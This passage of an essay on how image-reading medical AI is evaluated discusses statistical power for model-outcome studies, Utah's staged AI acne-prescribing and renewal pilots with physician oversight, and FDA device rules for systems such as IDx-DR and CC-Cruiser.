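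No study appears to have compared several models to see whether those with higher scores on board questions with images also have better clinical results. Alaa and colleagues compared seven models, but on text rather than images, and the CNS-Obsidian trial included only two models. By comparison, the studies that linked doctors' examination scores to their patients' survival included thousands of doctors.

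A useful study would not need thousands of models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation *r*, it would need about

(2.8 / artanh *r*)² + 3

models, which is 10 for a correlation of 0.8 and 29 for 0.5. But it would also need enough patients per model. With 35 cases each, as in the neurosurgery trial, a model's measured accuracy has a standard error of about 8 points. If the models' true accuracies had a standard deviation of 10 points, this noise alone would reduce a correlation of 0.8 to about 0.62. With 350 cases each, the correlation would fall only to about 0.77.

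### The Utah acne pilot

On 5 October 2026, Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the state had approved an app from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne. The app photographs the patient's face, asks about medical history and calculates a severity score, according to Sunil (2026) in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*.

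Unlike a chatbot, the AI system in the Utah pilot can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and it refers severe cases to a doctor. Physician review loosens over the year, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | Approve each prescription before the patient receives it |
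| Second | 500 | Review prescriptions every day, after the system has issued them |
| Third | The rest, until 5 October 2027 | Review a sample every week |

This resembles the supervision of residents, and it tests the system on the task it will actually do. The reassurance it gives depends on the number of patients. If none of *n* patients suffers a particular kind of error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. This limit is 3% after the first stage and 0.5% after the second. Reviewers may also miss an error if a photograph doesn't show the problem.

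Nolla Health says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier real cases. That figure is hard to interpret by itself. If nine in ten suitable patients would get the same cream, a program that always chose it would reach 90% agreement. Clinicians are also more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own opinion. A fairer test would have clinicians choose a treatment before seeing the system's recommendation, and would measure how often two clinicians agree.

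Utah's contract with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), waives certain state rules for twelve months. In it, the state expressly declines to endorse the technology and bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm the system causes.

In an earlier pilot approved by Utah, a system from the company Doctronic has handled renewals of existing prescriptions since January 2026, a task that does not involve images. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions and plans for physicians to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension and objected that nobody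 had consulted the board beforehand. The state declined, though it can cancel the pilot if the system misses its safety benchmarks.

TechTarget reported that, in the early data, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Clinicians who reviewed its recommendations agreed with most of them. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and that the disagreements between system and clinicians carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk. An outside team found possible weaknesses when people deliberately tried to mislead the system. The state plans to collect data on public health outcomes later, so for now the main measure is agreement with doctors.

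Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, said Utah's renewal pilot was in effect giving a medical licence to something that is not human. Sunil says that Bressman and other experts don't necessarily oppose AI prescribing, but want standards as rigorous as those for doctors. The stages of Utah's pilot provide some of the supervision that doctors get in training, but only for a single task.

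### What regulators ask of image-reading models

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne pilot raises the question of whether the app is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before launch. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that the FDA declined to comment on the renewal pilot and said the issue was outside its purview. The FDA may find it harder to take that view of the acne app, because the app analyses photographs. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports medical decisions from the rules for devices, but not software that analyses medical images.

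The FDA can require software that counts as a device to get clearance or approval before sale, depending on the type of device. The evidence for clearance or approval concerns a stated use in a stated group of patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Ophthalmology* cites IDx-DR, the first autonomous AI system for diagnosing diabetic eye disease, which has FDA approval. According to the review, there are few randomized trials of AI in ophthalmology, and most measure diagnostic accuracy instead of what happens to patients.

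In a trial with 350 participants, CC-Cruiser, a system for cataracts, made the right diagnosis in 87.4% of cases and the right treatment decision in 70.8%. Senior consultants did significantly better on both, but they took 8.53 minutes per diagnosis, compared with 2.79 for the system. A clinic might still want the system if it has no consultant, but probably not if it has several.

Evidence from use by doctors and patients is easiest to collect for a system that does one task. CC-Cruiser looks for cataracts, so a trial can measure how often it is right. GPT-4o can answer questions about conditions as different as cataracts, brain tumours and rashes, and a trial of one of these uses provides little evidence about the others.
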